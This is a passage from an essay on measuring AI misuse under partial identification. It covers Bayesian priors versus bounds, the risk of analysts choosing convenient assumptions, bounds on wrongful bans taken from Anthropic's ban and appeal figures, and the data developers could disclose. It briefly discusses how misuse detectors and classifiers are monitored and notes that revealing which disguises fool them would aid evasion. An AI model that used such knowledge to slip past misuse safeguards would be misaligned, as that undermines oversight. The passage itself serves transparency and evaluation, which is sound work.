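Bayesians may prefer to put a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before seeing the data, on the unknown sensitivity. This gives a single answer and uses expert knowledge, but data can't correct the prior within the identified set. In the opening example, the 600 flags could come from half of 1,200 misusers or 30% of 2,000. Someone who thought the first was four times as likely as the second before the trial must think the same afterwards, even with 100 million accounts. Molinari cites a result by Moon and Schorfheide that Bayesian intervals in such problems end up inside the identified set, so they exclude effects that are consistent with the data.

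A compromise is to use a single prior for the flag rates, where data can correct it, and consider every possible prior for the rest. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) studies such decision rules. A company with a well-founded prior can report the result from that prior beside the bounds, so readers can see how much the prior contributes.

The most serious objection is that analysts can pick assumptions to suit themselves. A company that wants to announce success could choose a sensitivity ratio of at least 0.8, while a critic could choose 0.5. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". To guard against this, the company should fix its assumptions before anyone sees the flags by group, and give an outsider the list of assumptions, the ranges, the evidence for each one, and the decision rule with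 its values for c and L. The company could still choose generous ranges at the start, so outsiders also need enough data to redo the calculation with their own ranges.

### What developers publish now

Current disclosures don't allow that. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports how many accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 updates.

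| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period. Misuse may have grown, the detectors may have improved, or the company may have removed many automated accounts. The figures also mix several kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and the Hub doesn't include the number of active accounts.

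The appeals give bounds on wrongful bans. Suppose Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and in the same period as the ban. Then at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.4%, were wrong. Only the 356,000 people who lost their appeals were certainly banned correctly, so the share of wrongful bans could be as high as 97%. If people who didn't appeal were no more likely to be innocent than those who did, the upper limit falls to 11%. The same calculation for the previous six months gives 0.1% to 3%. These bounds don't measure how much misuse escaped a ban or how much any safeguard prevented.

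Threat reports describe selected cases, so they don't give rates either. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases, an instance of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train another), involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It also mentions the safeguards that limit those models' use for cyberattacks. The safeguards may explain why there was only one case, but the models may also have had fewer users, been available for less time, or attracted people who were better at avoiding detection.

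Legal reporting requirements produce more figures, but not necessarily the ones needed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers moderation on only some features of its chat service, and says the required templates don't always suit such a service. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against practices from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They want developers to set measurable indicators of how well their safeguards work and keep checking them after deployment. An upper limit on the misuse that gets past a safeguard could be one such indicator.

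To calculate that limit or the effect of a safeguard, outsiders would need these figures:

| Figure | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Accounts and flags in each group, for each kind of misuse | Calculating the flag rates and the breakdown point |
| Random audits of unflagged accounts in each group, with the number read and the misuse found | Limiting the number of missed misusers |
| Dates of changes to detectors, thresholds and logging | Judging whether flag rates from different periods are comparable |

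The dates matter because Anthropic (2026) says it regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use its models. Results from testers in each group would help estimate the sensitivity ratio.

A company might reasonably worry that publishing these figures would help attackers. Publishing which disguises fool the detector would help them, but total flags and audit counts reveal much less. The company could show the more sensitive results to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the range for s1/s0 that the reviewer accepts.
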